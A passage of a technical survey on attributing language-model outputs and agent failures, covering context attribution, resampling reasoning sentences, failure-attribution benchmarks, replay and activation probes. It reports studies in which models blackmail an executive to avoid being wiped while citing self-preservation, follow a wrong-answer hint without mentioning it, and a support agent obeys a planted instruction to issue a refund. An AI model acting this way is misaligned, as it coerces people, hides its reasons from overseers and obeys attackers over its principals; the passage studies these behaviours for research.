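Context attribution works well when an answer depends on a few sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that even in news summaries, each sentence depended on only a few sentences of the article.

Trinh and colleagues' results suggest that influence is somewhat more spread out in summaries than in answers to questions. When passages were ranked by ContextCite's scores on Llama-3-8B, deleting the top passage produced about a third of the drop from deleting the top five on news summaries, compared with about half on two question-answering datasets. The scores still predicted the effects of new deletions on summaries very well, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But summarizing a news story in three sentences isn't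 a hard case, since a few sentences of the article may contain most of what the summary needs.

Counting is harder for random deletion. Suppose a report mentions 12 accidents and a model correctly answers "12". Deleting any one mention changes the correct answer to 11, so leave-one-out rightly gives all 12 mentions a large effect. But if each run randomly deletes half the text, all 12 mentions survive in only about one run in 4,096. A set of 32 runs would almost never include one where the remaining text supports the answer "12", so the linear model would have almost nothing to learn from.

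Leave-one-out also fails on majority questions. Suppose 60 of 101 reviews are positive, and the model answers that most are. No single deletion can change that answer, so leave-one-out assigns every review an effect of zero. Under random deletions, each positive review has an average effect of about +0.016 on the probability of the answer and each negative review about −0.016. The signs are right, but with 32 runs the sampling error is about four times as large as the effect. The answer changes only after someone deletes about 20 positive reviews. The count of 60 positive and 41 negative reviews explains the answer better than any ranking of the reviews.

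### Following influence through the model's own text

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the prompt affects the answer partly through that reasoning. To score a single statement, Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep the earlier part of the response fixed. Suppose a problem says that each box holds 4 pens, that Ana has 3 boxes and that she gives away 5 pens. The model writes "4 × 3 = 12" and then "12 − 5 = 7". Because "12" stays in the response when "7" is scored, deleting the sentence about boxes may hardly change the probability of "7".

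Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, chain the attributions together. They score each generated sentence against the prompt and against all earlier generated sentences, set negative scores to zero, and rescale the rest to sum to one. If $A$ is the table of these direct shares, the total influence is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I-A)^{-1},$$

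where each higher power adds paths that are one step longer. In the example, suppose "12" draws equally on the first two facts, and "7" draws 0.8 on "12" and 0.2 on the fact about giving pens away. Direct attribution to the prompt finds only the last fact, at 0.2. Chaining gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

Walker and Ewetz tested this on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, using four small models and five ways of computing the direct scores. They measured coverage, the share of relevant sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. Chaining improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons. With single-sentence deletions on Qwen 3 4B, coverage rose from 0.191 to 0.442. But coverage favors any method that spreads its scores evenly, so deletion tests are better evidence. In all 80 comparisons on three datasets, deleting prompt sentences in the chained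 order reduced the output's probability faster than deleting them in the direct order.

Chaining also has weaknesses. It discards negative influence, so a sentence that steered the model away from a wrong answer may disappear from the explanation. It also assumes that a sentence passes on everything it contains in fixed proportions. If a generated sentence states two facts and the answer uses only one, the sources of both get credit. When the direct scores come from single deletions, a repeated fact still looks unimportant.

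### Replacing a sentence of reasoning

Unlike a passage in the prompt, a reasoning step is written by the model, which can write a different one in its place and continue from there. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used such replacements to measure the importance of each sentence. They studied DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, taking one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences.

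An older approach interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once. By this measure, calculations mattered most. However, a plan can determine the result long before the model can state it, so an answer forced right after the plan would not yet reflect the plan's effect.

Bogdan and colleagues instead let the model finish its reasoning, 100 times with sentence $S_i$ in place and 100 times from just before it. In the second set the model writes some other sentence $T_i$, which may say the same thing in different words. They therefore keep only the runs in which $T_i$ differs in meaning from $S_i$, according to a model that compares sentences. The counterfactual importance is

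$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big],$$

where $A$ is the final answer with the sentence and $A'$ the answer without it. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p\,\|\,q] = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$ is zero if the two distributions are the same. If the model is right in 90% of runs with the sentence and 50% without it, and all its wrong answers agree, the importance is about 0.51.

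Sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked from an earlier idea, scored higher than calculations and recalled facts. Calculations can be necessary for the answer and still score low, because once the model has a plan, it usually does the same calculation anyway.

The resampling evidence comes from only ten problems. Bogdan and colleagues also used a second method, blocking the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measuring the change in each later sentence. These effects correlated positively with the resampling results in 19 of 20 solutions, but only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20. Part of this discrepancy is expected because blocking attention targets direct effects, while resampling also includes indirect ones.

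### Ideas that come back

Replacing one sentence doesn't stop the model from expressing the same idea a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this in a scenario where a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. They took 20 reasoning texts from each of four models, all ending in blackmail, and ran 100 continuations per sentence. They also measured each idea's resilience, which is the number of times they had to resample before the idea stopped reappearing.

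Their second measure of importance uses only runs in which the idea never returns:

$$\text{importance}{+}{+}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big].$$

All kinds of sentences seemed about equally important under the original measure, but plans stood out under the stricter one. Statements about self-preservation, such as the claim that survival comes first, disappeared after about one to four attempts and had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, that importance corresponds to a shift of two to four percentage points. Macar and colleagues suggest that these statements rationalise the blackmail more than they cause it, but do not rule out a motive that the model never writes down.

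The high score for plans may partly reflect selection, because choosing runs by what the model wrote later isn't the same as intervening. A run in which the model never mentions threatening the executive is almost by definition a run without blackmail. The low score for self-preservation is harder to explain this way.

The source of a replacement also matters. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences of doubt or ethical concern, blackmail rates barely changed. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. Experiments with handwritten edits may therefore underestimate how much written reasoning affects a model's decisions, at least in such scenarios.

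Sometimes no single sentence in a model's reasoning is responsible for its answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose 40 cases in which it followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from each question, gave the model the first part of its earlier reasoning, and let it continue. The more of that reasoning they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rate usually rose gradually. Ranking the sentences would describe this effect poorly, as it would for the 101 reviews.

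Resampling can also distinguish sentences that cause a decision from those that only announce it. In a test where a model decided whether to interview job applicants, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already determined it. A sentence stating that the question was only whether to interview the applicant raised the model's acceptance rate by one to eight percentage points, depending on the résumé.

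### When a deletion changes nothing

If deleting or replacing a part changes the answer, that is direct evidence that the part affected the answer, which neither attention weights nor a probe's score provides. The change doesn't show how the model used the part, and a text with half its sentences missing may disrupt the model's processing in other ways.

A deletion with no effect is much harder to interpret. Each possible reason calls for a different follow-up experiment:

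| Why nothing changed | What a further experiment would show |
|---|---|
| The part is irrelevant | Adding it to other selections of the text also makes no difference |
| Another passage says the same thing | Either passage is enough alone, and deleting both changes the answer |
| The model already knows the fact | The model gives the same answer with no context |
| Many parts each contribute a little | Deleting larger and larger groups eventually changes the answer |
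| The model writes the idea again | The answer changes only in runs where the idea stays away |

When passages can substitute for each other, the obvious solution is to delete them as a group, but a long text has too many groups to try them all. Researchers could delete sentences with similar meanings together, which would catch plain repetition but miss passages that look unrelated and lead to the same conclusion, such as a birth certificate and a school record that establish someone's age.

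## Finding the step that decided an agent's run

When an agent's run fails, the developer has to find out where it went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution. It means using the record of the failed run to identify the step that caused the failure and, if several agents took part, the agent responsible.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call paid out the money, but the agent had decided on the refund one step earlier. That decision depended on the message, which isn't one of the agent's steps.

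### Accuracy on recorded failures

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the task along with Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Their best results were 53.5% accuracy for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step. Naming the agent is easier because an agent may act several times in a run, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026).

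The benchmark has 126 runs from algorithm-generated systems, averaging 8.7 steps, and 58 from hand-crafted systems, averaging 51.6 steps. The table gives step accuracy for some of the best methods of late 2026 and a simple method that puts the whole record into one prompt.

| Method | Model | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record in one prompt | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39.7% | 3.4% |
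| RAFFLES | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47.6% | 36.2% |
| CoLFA | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 52.4% | 32.8% |
| CoLFA | GLM-5.3-Flash | 54.8% | 29.3% |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| ReCast | Qwen3.5-27B | 45.4% | 33.3% |

The first four rows come from *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026), which gave the models the correct answer to each task. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested SOAP without the answers, on half of the runs. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained its method on other failed runs with labelled steps. Because these setups differ, small differences in the table mean little. On the long runs, RAFFLES beats CoLFA by two runs out of 58 when both use the same model.

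On both parts combined, CoLFA's best result is 46.7%. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 50.0%, apparently on the same benchmark, for a method that filters the record before another method analyses it. Step accuracy has more than tripled since 2025, but the best methods still miss about half of the labelled steps.

CoLFA also shows that accuracy depends on what the model has to read. It selects steps by working backwards from the final result, following handoffs between agents and any distinctive numbers, identifiers or quotations that recur. The model then reads the selected steps in detail and the rest in outline. GLM-5.3-Flash was 46.7% accurate with this selection and 39.1% accurate when it read every step in full.

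Longer runs remain much harder. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) contains 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. Luo and colleagues tested nine methods on these runs. The most accurate, CoLFA, found the exact step in only 23.6% of them and came within five steps in 36.2%. Its average error was 35 steps.

### Where the labels come from

These scores measure agreement with a label, so they depend on what the label means. Jin and colleagues give a formal definition. Suppose someone replaces the action at step $t$ with a correct one, leaves the earlier steps alone and lets the system continue from there. If the run now succeeds, step $t$ is a decisive error. The label is the earliest such step:

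$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{correcting step } t \text{ makes the run succeed}\,\} .$$

Applying this definition strictly would require reruns, but labellers often rely on judgement. People labelled the steps in Who&When. Jin and colleagues used three language models as judges for their own training set, and all three agreed on 766 of 1,496 failed runs (51%).

In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) also used language models to label the part of the record that led to a given action, whether or not the action was a failure. One model proposed labels for 1,351 runs and another reviewed them. The paper mentions human review, but it describes only automated validation and gives no rate of agreement.

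A method can also match labels without analysing the failure. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was correct for 67% to 96% of the failures they studied. This rule would do badly on Who&When, where the labelled steps usually come earlier, but other benchmarks have different patterns that simple rules can exploit. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined runs in which researchers had inserted an error. In one group of these runs, the agent wrote no reasoning after the error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time.

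The audit found such cues in Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When. ReCast scores 91.4% on Who&When Pro after training on part of it, compared with 33% to 45% on Who&When. Learning the cues could partly explain the higher score.

### Changing a step and rerunning the rest

Shah's method tests causes by experiment, much as researchers do when they resample sentences of a model's reasoning. It works as follows:

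1. Restore the exact state before step $k$, including the instructions, the available tools and all earlier messages.
2. Have the same model decide step $k$ again, with nothing else changed.
3. Let the agent continue to the end, and repeat this $K$ times.
4. Compare the share of bad outcomes with the original run, which ended badly.
5. Do the same for every other step.

The method can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model.

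Randomness makes the results hard to interpret, because when the agent reruns from one step, every later step can also turn out differently. Suppose the support agent decides to issue the refund in 40% of reruns, and everything afterwards follows from that decision. Rerunning from the order lookup lowers the rate of bad outcomes from 100% to 40%, even though the lookup was harmless. Rerunning from the decision lowers it by the same amount, and rerunning from the tool call doesn't lower it at all.

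Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a rerun still changes the outcome by a statistically detectable amount, which in this example is the decision. Shah calls this step the point of commitment because the agent no longer rescues the run after it.

The rule needs many reruns to work reliably. With 20 reruns per step and a standard 95% bootstrap interval, at least four must succeed for the effect to count as different from zero. If redoing a step's decision makes the run succeed one time in ten, four or more of the 20 reruns would succeed only about 13% of the time. The method would usually miss that step and select an earlier one, or none.

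Hosted models can also give different outputs for identical inputs, even at their least random setting, so Shah reports how often a replay reproduces the original actions. A local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed can reproduce those actions exactly.

Two steps may also cause a failure only in combination. Shah tested this with a synthetic model in which the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong in 30% of reruns. Rerunning from the first step repeats both and lowers the rate of bad outcomes from 100% to 9%. Rerunning from the second repeats only the second step and lowers the rate from 100% to 30%. The separate effects, 0.91 and 0.70, add up to 1.61, well above the total possible effect of 0.91.

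Shapley values avoid this double counting. The exact value is 0.455 for each of the two steps. Shah estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for them, and about zero for a third, irrelevant step. The point-of-commitment rule would have identified only the second step, although both were necessary for the failure.

But Shapley values require holding some later steps fixed while the agent decides earlier ones again. In the refund example, this could mean calling the refund tool after the agent has decided to refuse the refund. We can compute such a run, but it would never occur naturally, so it is unclear what we can learn from its outcome about the original failure.

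In the other synthetic test, the method correctly identified the second of three steps as the decisive one. Shah demonstrates the tool on the refund agent but doesn't report its accuracy on real agent failures, so we can't compare it with the accuracy figures on Who&When.

The number of model calls grows with the square of the run's length, because each step needs its own reruns and a rerun from an early step repeats most of the run. If each step takes one model call, rerunning a 50-step run 20 times from every step takes 25,500 calls. For a run of 156 steps, the average in LongRCA Bench, it takes about 245,000. The agent's tools must also be safe to run again. Shah used simulated tools, since a real refund can't be issued 20 times for an experiment.

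### Testing a proposed repair

It takes much less compute to have a model read the record and propose a single change, and then test only that change. Canale and Soulis (2026) did this in *ReplayRCA* with 62 failed runs from a simulated back office, where agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. The simulation is deterministic, so they could restore any earlier state exactly. A diagnosing model chose a step $t$ and a replacement action $a'$, and the original agent continued from there five times.

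They compared this with a placebo, in which the agent's own action $a_t$ stayed in place and the agent again continued five times. If $Y_j$ is 1 when continuation $j$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, the score is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') \;-\; \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t) .$$

As a placebo, Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs after a randomly chosen step without changing anything, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without this control, a useless diagnosis would seem to repair more than a quarter of failures.

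The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points over the placebo, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Every model failed to repair the same five runs. Forcing one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to change the last step lowered its score from 45.2 to 28.1, so changing the last step, the shortcut that Naagarajan and Streif found, works poorly here.

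Two models chose the same step in 62% of comparisons. GPT-6 Luna matched its own first choice on a second attempt in only 74% of runs. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because more than one change can repair a run. In one run of 44 steps, the agent was paying a customer compensation for late deliveries and sent an incomplete email at step 43. Nine models rewrote the email, and four or five of five continuations succeeded after each rewrite, compared with one of five for the placebo. Two other models had the agent look up a particular order at step 34, which led to three successes, compared with none for the placebo.

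A benchmark with one label per run would mark one of these repairs as wrong. When Canale and Soulis scored the models by how often each one chose the most popular step, GPT-6 Astra came first, although it ranked eighth at repairing runs.

Diagnosing a failure afterwards can also be easier than preventing it. In a second test, models were shown the same runs step by step and could replace one action, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol's effect on the failing runs fell from 45.2 points in the first test to 30.6 in the second. The other three models that took both tests showed no significant difference.

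### Scoring the record without rerunning it

Some methods don't rerun the agent. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why an agent took a particular action, even if the task ended well. In one of its examples, a customer asks about a delayed shipment and the agent immediately issues a refund. The agent's memory contains a note that earlier refunds had earned high ratings. No tool failed and the customer may be pleased, so a search for errors could easily miss the problem.

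They split the record into components, such as a user message, a tool result or a retrieved memory, and reveal them to the model one at a time. If $C_1, \ldots, C_i$ are the components so far and $a$ is the action to explain, the score of component $i$ is

$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_{i-1}) .$$

In the refund example, the score should jump when the memory appears. For each sentence in the highest-scoring components, the method then measures how much the action's probability falls when that sentence is removed and how much of the probability the sentence supports alone. Qian and colleagues tried the method on eight runs they had built, so their case studies illustrate it but can't show how often it is right.

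Unlike a Shapley value, this score uses only one order, the one in which events happened. The earlier of two components gets all the credit if either would be enough for the action, and the later one gets it all if the action needs both.

Chen and colleagues compared this score with leave-one-out effects on 1,349 of their runs. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled component first.

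| Action to explain | Gain when revealed | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the user's task | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe action | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusal | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 36.9% | 53.7% |

Leave-one-out did better overall but much worse on ordinary tasks, where the labelled cause is usually the user's request. This may be because later steps repeat the request or act on it, so the model can still infer the request after leave-one-out deletes it. Consistent with this explanation, leave-one-out ranked the cause of an unsafe action first in 85.2% of cases when the cause came immediately before the action, but in 36.8% when other components came between them.

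SOAP, the method of Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, tries to correct for such later traces. A language model reads the failed run, and SOAP averages its activations over each step. It compares the result with the main directions of variation among steps from other failed runs, and gives a high score $S_i$ to steps that align weakly with a chosen group of these directions. Because an early mistake can make many later steps look abnormal, SOAP then passes some of their scores back:

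$$\tilde S_i = S_i + \gamma\,\frac{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}\,S_t}{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}} ,$$

where $w_{i,t}$ is the share of attention that step $t$ pays to step $i$. Suppose an early step scores 2, the final step scores 3, and only the final step draws on the early one. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the early step rises to 3.8 and overtakes the final step.

On the short Who&When runs, passing scores back raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6%. On the long runs, where an error has more time to spread, accuracy rose only from 33.3% to 34.5%. The attention weights come from the model that reads the record, so they may not match how the agents connected the steps.

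Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe SOAP as needing no step labels for training, but they used labelled runs to choose its settings. On the short runs, before any scores were passed back, accuracy was 39.2% with the chosen group of directions and 12.2% with all of them. Much of SOAP's success there therefore came from the labels of about 25 runs.

### Runs without a single decisive step

Most of these methods and benchmarks assume that each failed run has one decisive step. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) prompts a model to identify the "SINGLE critical step" and to prefer the earliest of several similar candidates. A model that follows these instructions can't report that several steps were jointly responsible.

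There is a mathematical argument for the assumption. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) considers tasks that are solvable at the start, in a deterministic environment with a limited number of steps. Let $\nu_t$ be 1 if the task is still solvable after step $t$ and 0 if it isn't. Once a task has become unsolvable it stays so, and a failed run ends with $\nu_t = 0$. Every failed run therefore has exactly one first fatal step:

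$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \nu_t = 0\,\} .$$

The proof is correct, but this step may not be the one a developer needs. Suppose a travel agent writes down the wrong date at step 2 and buys a non-refundable ticket at step 9. The first fatal step is 9, because the agent could have corrected the date until then. The decisive step, as Jin and colleagues define it, is 2. Shah's rule could give step 8 if the agent sometimes rechecks the date there, or step 2 if it never does. All three answers are correct by their own definitions, but they suggest different fixes: reading dates more carefully, rechecking them, or asking for confirmation before payment.

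Loops cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent is limited to 30 steps, starts repeating itself at step 10 and at that point needs five more steps to finish. The task becomes unsolvable only at step 26, when four steps remain, but the useful answer is step 10, where the loop began. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* has a separate "loop-onset" reading for such cases.

Naagarajan and Streif measured how often a failed run contains a step that makes success impossible. They used simulated airline and retail customer service tasks, where success depends on the final state of a database. For each failed run, they looked for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. They found such a change in only 66 of 596 failed runs (11.1%). The share was about 2% in the retail tasks and nearly 40% in the airline tasks.

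In the other 530 runs, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task was still possible. For these, Naagarajan and Streif labeled the step where the agent gave up, which explains why the last step was so often the correct answer. Their result is consistent with the proof, because stopping ends the run and is therefore itself fatal. These failures may still have an earlier cause, such as a rule the agent misread ten steps before, which a test that checks only changes to the database can't detect.

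Small errors can also add up. Suppose an agent overspends by $30 on each of four hotel bookings, $120 in all. If the trip's budget has $100 to spare, correcting any one booking keeps the trip within budget, so all four are decisive and choosing the earliest is arbitrary. If the budget has only $50 to spare, the agent would have to correct three bookings, so no single step is decisive even though the errors are the same. This assumes that the agent repeats its other choices. In a real rerun, it might notice the first correction and change its later bookings as well.

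LongRCA Bench contains a real case of a repeated error. In steps 73 to 77, an agent recorded several places to stay and each time treated the price per night as the price for two nights. The label is step 73, the first of these mistakes, but the system finally chose a place recorded in step 74, so correcting step 73 alone might not have changed the outcome.

The benchmark also has a rule for errors that a later agent could have caught. If one agent gives a faulty instruction and another carries it out, the label goes to the instruction, and the second agent is blamed only for errors it adds. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but a check by the second agent might have prevented the failure just as well as a correct instruction.

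Researchers can label several steps instead of assuming that one decided the run. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators marked every step that contributed to a failure and discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed. If an agent keeps repeating a failed search, for example, every attempt after the first counts as a contributing step.

Another option is to record which kinds of error occur anywhere in a run. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula and colleagues found that state-tracking errors, in which an agent loses track of the current situation, were 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. This comparison doesn't require a decisive step, but it doesn't show that the errors caused the failures. Failed runs are often longer, which gives these errors more chances to occur, and an agent may lose track because the run has already gone wrong.

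Chaduvula and colleagues contrast this with a static prediction task, where standard attribution methods ranked the input features consistently (a rank correlation of 0.86). They conclude that agents need explanations based on the whole run. Their two experiments alone can't establish this, because both the task and the kind of explanation changed between them. A consistent ranking can also be wrong, so the 0.86 correlation doesn't show that the static explanations were better. A fairer comparison would apply both kinds of explanation to the same agent runs and test which more often leads to a successful repair.

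## Reading a model's activations while it acts as an agent

Replaying a run can show which step could have changed the outcome, but not why the model took that step. The model's activations may contain this information. The model also computes them before the agent acts, so a probe on them could detect a mistake in time to prevent it.

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) examines one mistake of web agents in this way. At each step, the agent received a task, a summary of a live web page and a list of the actions available on that page, and had to copy one action from the list. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, and over 300 runs it invented 32.6% of its 2,071 actions instead of copying them. Many of the invented actions targeted elements such as "Search" or "Find", which would have suited the agent's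 plan if the page had contained them. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, the agent tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list, although it could have clicked "Shop".

### Predicting and correcting the error

Aghzal and colleagues trained linear probes at three points: the end of the prompt (before the model had written anything), the start of the selector (the field that identifies a page element), and the start of the selector's value.

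The best probe at the end of the prompt predicted invented actions with an AUROC of 0.80 on held-out runs. The signal was much stronger at the start of the selector, even in the model's first layer. Little processing has happened by that layer, so the probe may partly have detected the error from what the model had just written, such as a choice to type instead of click.

The researchers then steered the model towards valid actions. With $\hat v$ as a vector of length 1 that points towards the valid side of the probe's boundary, they replaced the activation $h$ with

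$$h' = h + \alpha \hat v .$$

The table gives the results at the strength $\alpha$ that fixed the most errors.

| Position and layer of the probe | Invented actions fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| End of prompt, layer 18 | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Start of selector, layer 17 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| Start of selector's value, layer 18 | 46.3% | 10.1% |

The paper's two main figures, an AUROC of 0.80 and a fix rate of 85%, come from different probes. One of these probes predicts the error before the model writes anything, but steering with it fixed fewer than half of the errors.

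The percentages are consistent with a test on 41 invented actions and about 130 valid ones, so 85.4% would be 35 of the 41. In 1,000 actions with the same share of invented actions as in the study, the best steering would leave about 48 of the 326 invented actions uncorrected and turn about 47 valid actions into invented ones. The error rate would fall from 32.6% to 9.5%, and steering would have caused about half of the remaining errors.

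A "fixed" action also only has to appear on the list, so clicking "Careers" instead of using an imaginary search box would count. Aghzal and colleagues don't report whether steered agents completed more tasks.

Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, tracked how steering changed models' individual decisions to call a tool, ask for clarification, answer directly or decline. In Phi-3.5-mini, steering raised the number of correct decisions by 55, but it made 52 of the 93 correct decisions it was applied to wrong. When steering moved Qwen3-8B away from the wrong choice under study, the model made the right choice 73% of the time and a different wrong choice the rest of the time.

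### Four assumptions about where a decision is made

Researchers have had the most success tracing decisions through a network when the inputs were short and fixed. Aghzal and colleagues argue that this success depended on four assumptions: few components are responsible for the decision, few input positions are responsible, different steps have comparable baselines, and the decision happens at one moment.

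If a few components caused the invented actions, changing them should correct many of the errors. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The researchers amplified each feed-forward network tenfold and added noise to each head, one at a time, while the model was writing valid actions. Most changes had little effect. Some produced invalid actions, but these were often gibberish, unlike the plausible search boxes the agent normally invented.

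They then changed components in groups, trying more than 40 configurations. The best one tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved the feed-forward output in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of invented actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones, or about 29 repairs and 16 new errors per 1,000 actions. This is evidence against a small group of components being responsible for the invented actions, but scaling outputs is a crude test. A head may matter because of which words it copies, and scaling its output doesn't change that.

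Aghzal and colleagues used activation patching to find which input positions led the model to write "Search". They took cases in which it had done so, added noise to one part of the input, and then restored the original activations one place at a time. The action list influenced the choice, since the probability of "Search" was 0.33 with noise in the list, compared with 0.67 or 0.68 with noise in the task description or at the start of the selector.

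Restoring activations brought back up to 0.36 of the lost probability, with the largest recovery in layer 27, the model's last. If the restored position was the one where the model predicts the word, as the figures suggest, restoring it would recover the answer almost by definition. The experiment doesn't show which entries in the list, or which of their properties, led the model to write "Search".

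The agent doesn't always need the list either. In half of the valid steps, it had already used the same selector value in an earlier step, and the prompt included its recent steps. When noise destroyed the list, the agent could recover the value from that history. This is the OR case again, where either source is enough, so damaging one changes little.

Activation patching often relies on a pair of inputs that differ in one respect. For example, replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" changes a model's answer from Paris to Rome. To create such pairs for the web agent, the researchers deleted its chosen action from the list of actions and ran the agent again. The agent invented an action in only 38% of cases. One step later, the original and altered runs chose the same action only 28% of the time, and the pages they had reached shared about half of their words.

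Activations from these later steps have no common baseline, but at the step where the researchers deleted the action, the two prompts are still nearly identical. The 38% of cases that produced an invented action therefore provide usable pairs, and patching activations between the two prompts in each pair could have shown more about what triggers the error.

The probe at the end of the prompt predicts invented actions with an AUROC of 0.80. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the model has already committed to an invented action before it starts writing. The result doesn't establish this, because the probe could be detecting a feature of the page that makes the error likely. For example, if the agent invents search boxes mainly on pages that have none, a probe that detected the missing search box would predict the error before the model had decided anything. Comparing the probe with a predictor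 that uses only the page's text would help to separate these explanations.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model, gpt-oss-20b, move through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and each time made it choose one of four moves. The probability of the move it finally made rose gradually, from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. These results fit a decision that forms over a stretch of text better than one made at a single token, although a forced choice can miss a plan that the model can't yet turn into a move.

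### What a good predictor leaves unexplained

The steering result goes further than prediction by showing that changing activations along one direction changes the action. An explanation would also have to identify what in the page or the history puts the activations on the wrong side of the boundary for some pages but not others.

Steering worked less well when the list of actions changed format, which shows that the account was incomplete. Aghzal and colleagues replaced the JSON-formatted list with a numbered one and kept the tasks and selectors the same. Steering with the same direction then fixed 58.1% of invented actions instead of 85.4%, and still broke 7.0% of valid ones. The 58.1% figure fits 18 of 31 cases, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

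They infer that the direction partly encodes the format of the list. That is plausible, but the new format may also have led the agent to make different errors that are harder to correct. Training a new probe on the numbered lists would help distinguish these explanations. If the new probe's direction differed and steering with it worked as well as before, the original direction was specific to the format. If steering with the new direction still fixed few errors, the errors were probably harder to correct.

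Detection can also be perfect when steering fails. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a small model, Gemma 2 2B, about real places and invented ones such as "Norlandia". A probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly, but steering with the difference between their average activations led the model to make up answers more often. For a simpler behaviour, the formatting of the model's output, one direction worked for both detection and control.

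An agent may have the right information and act against it. In three cases where the grid agent walked into a wall, Okcu and colleagues asked the model separately whether that direction was blocked, and it correctly said yes. A probe that found this knowledge in the activations would have been accurate, but it would not have explained why the agent moved that way.

Aghzal and colleagues also looked for an explanation among the features of a sparse autoencoder that others had trained on ordinary text. The ten features that differed most between invented and valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words. The researchers attribute this to the training text, which contained few agent runs. But they searched only layer 27, and steering worked best in layers 17 and 18, so other layers may contain useful features.

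### Labelling steps by what happens afterwards

An invented action is easy to recognise because it isn't on the list. Most steps have no such check. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, derive labels for them from the final outcome. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to act in two text-based environments, ScienceWorld, which has simple science experiments, and ALFWorld, which has household tasks. Their method works as follows:

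1. Let the agent finish the task several times from step $t$. The average final reward is the step's reward, $r_t$.
2. Compare $r_t$ with the rewards of two reference groups, one of successful steps and one of failing steps.
3. Label the step if its reward fits one group and not the other.
4. Train a probe to predict the label from the activation at that step, with a separate probe for each layer and step number.

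The comparison uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that measures how unusual a new value is compared with a reference group. With $n_s$ successful and $n_f$ failing reference steps, the two scores are

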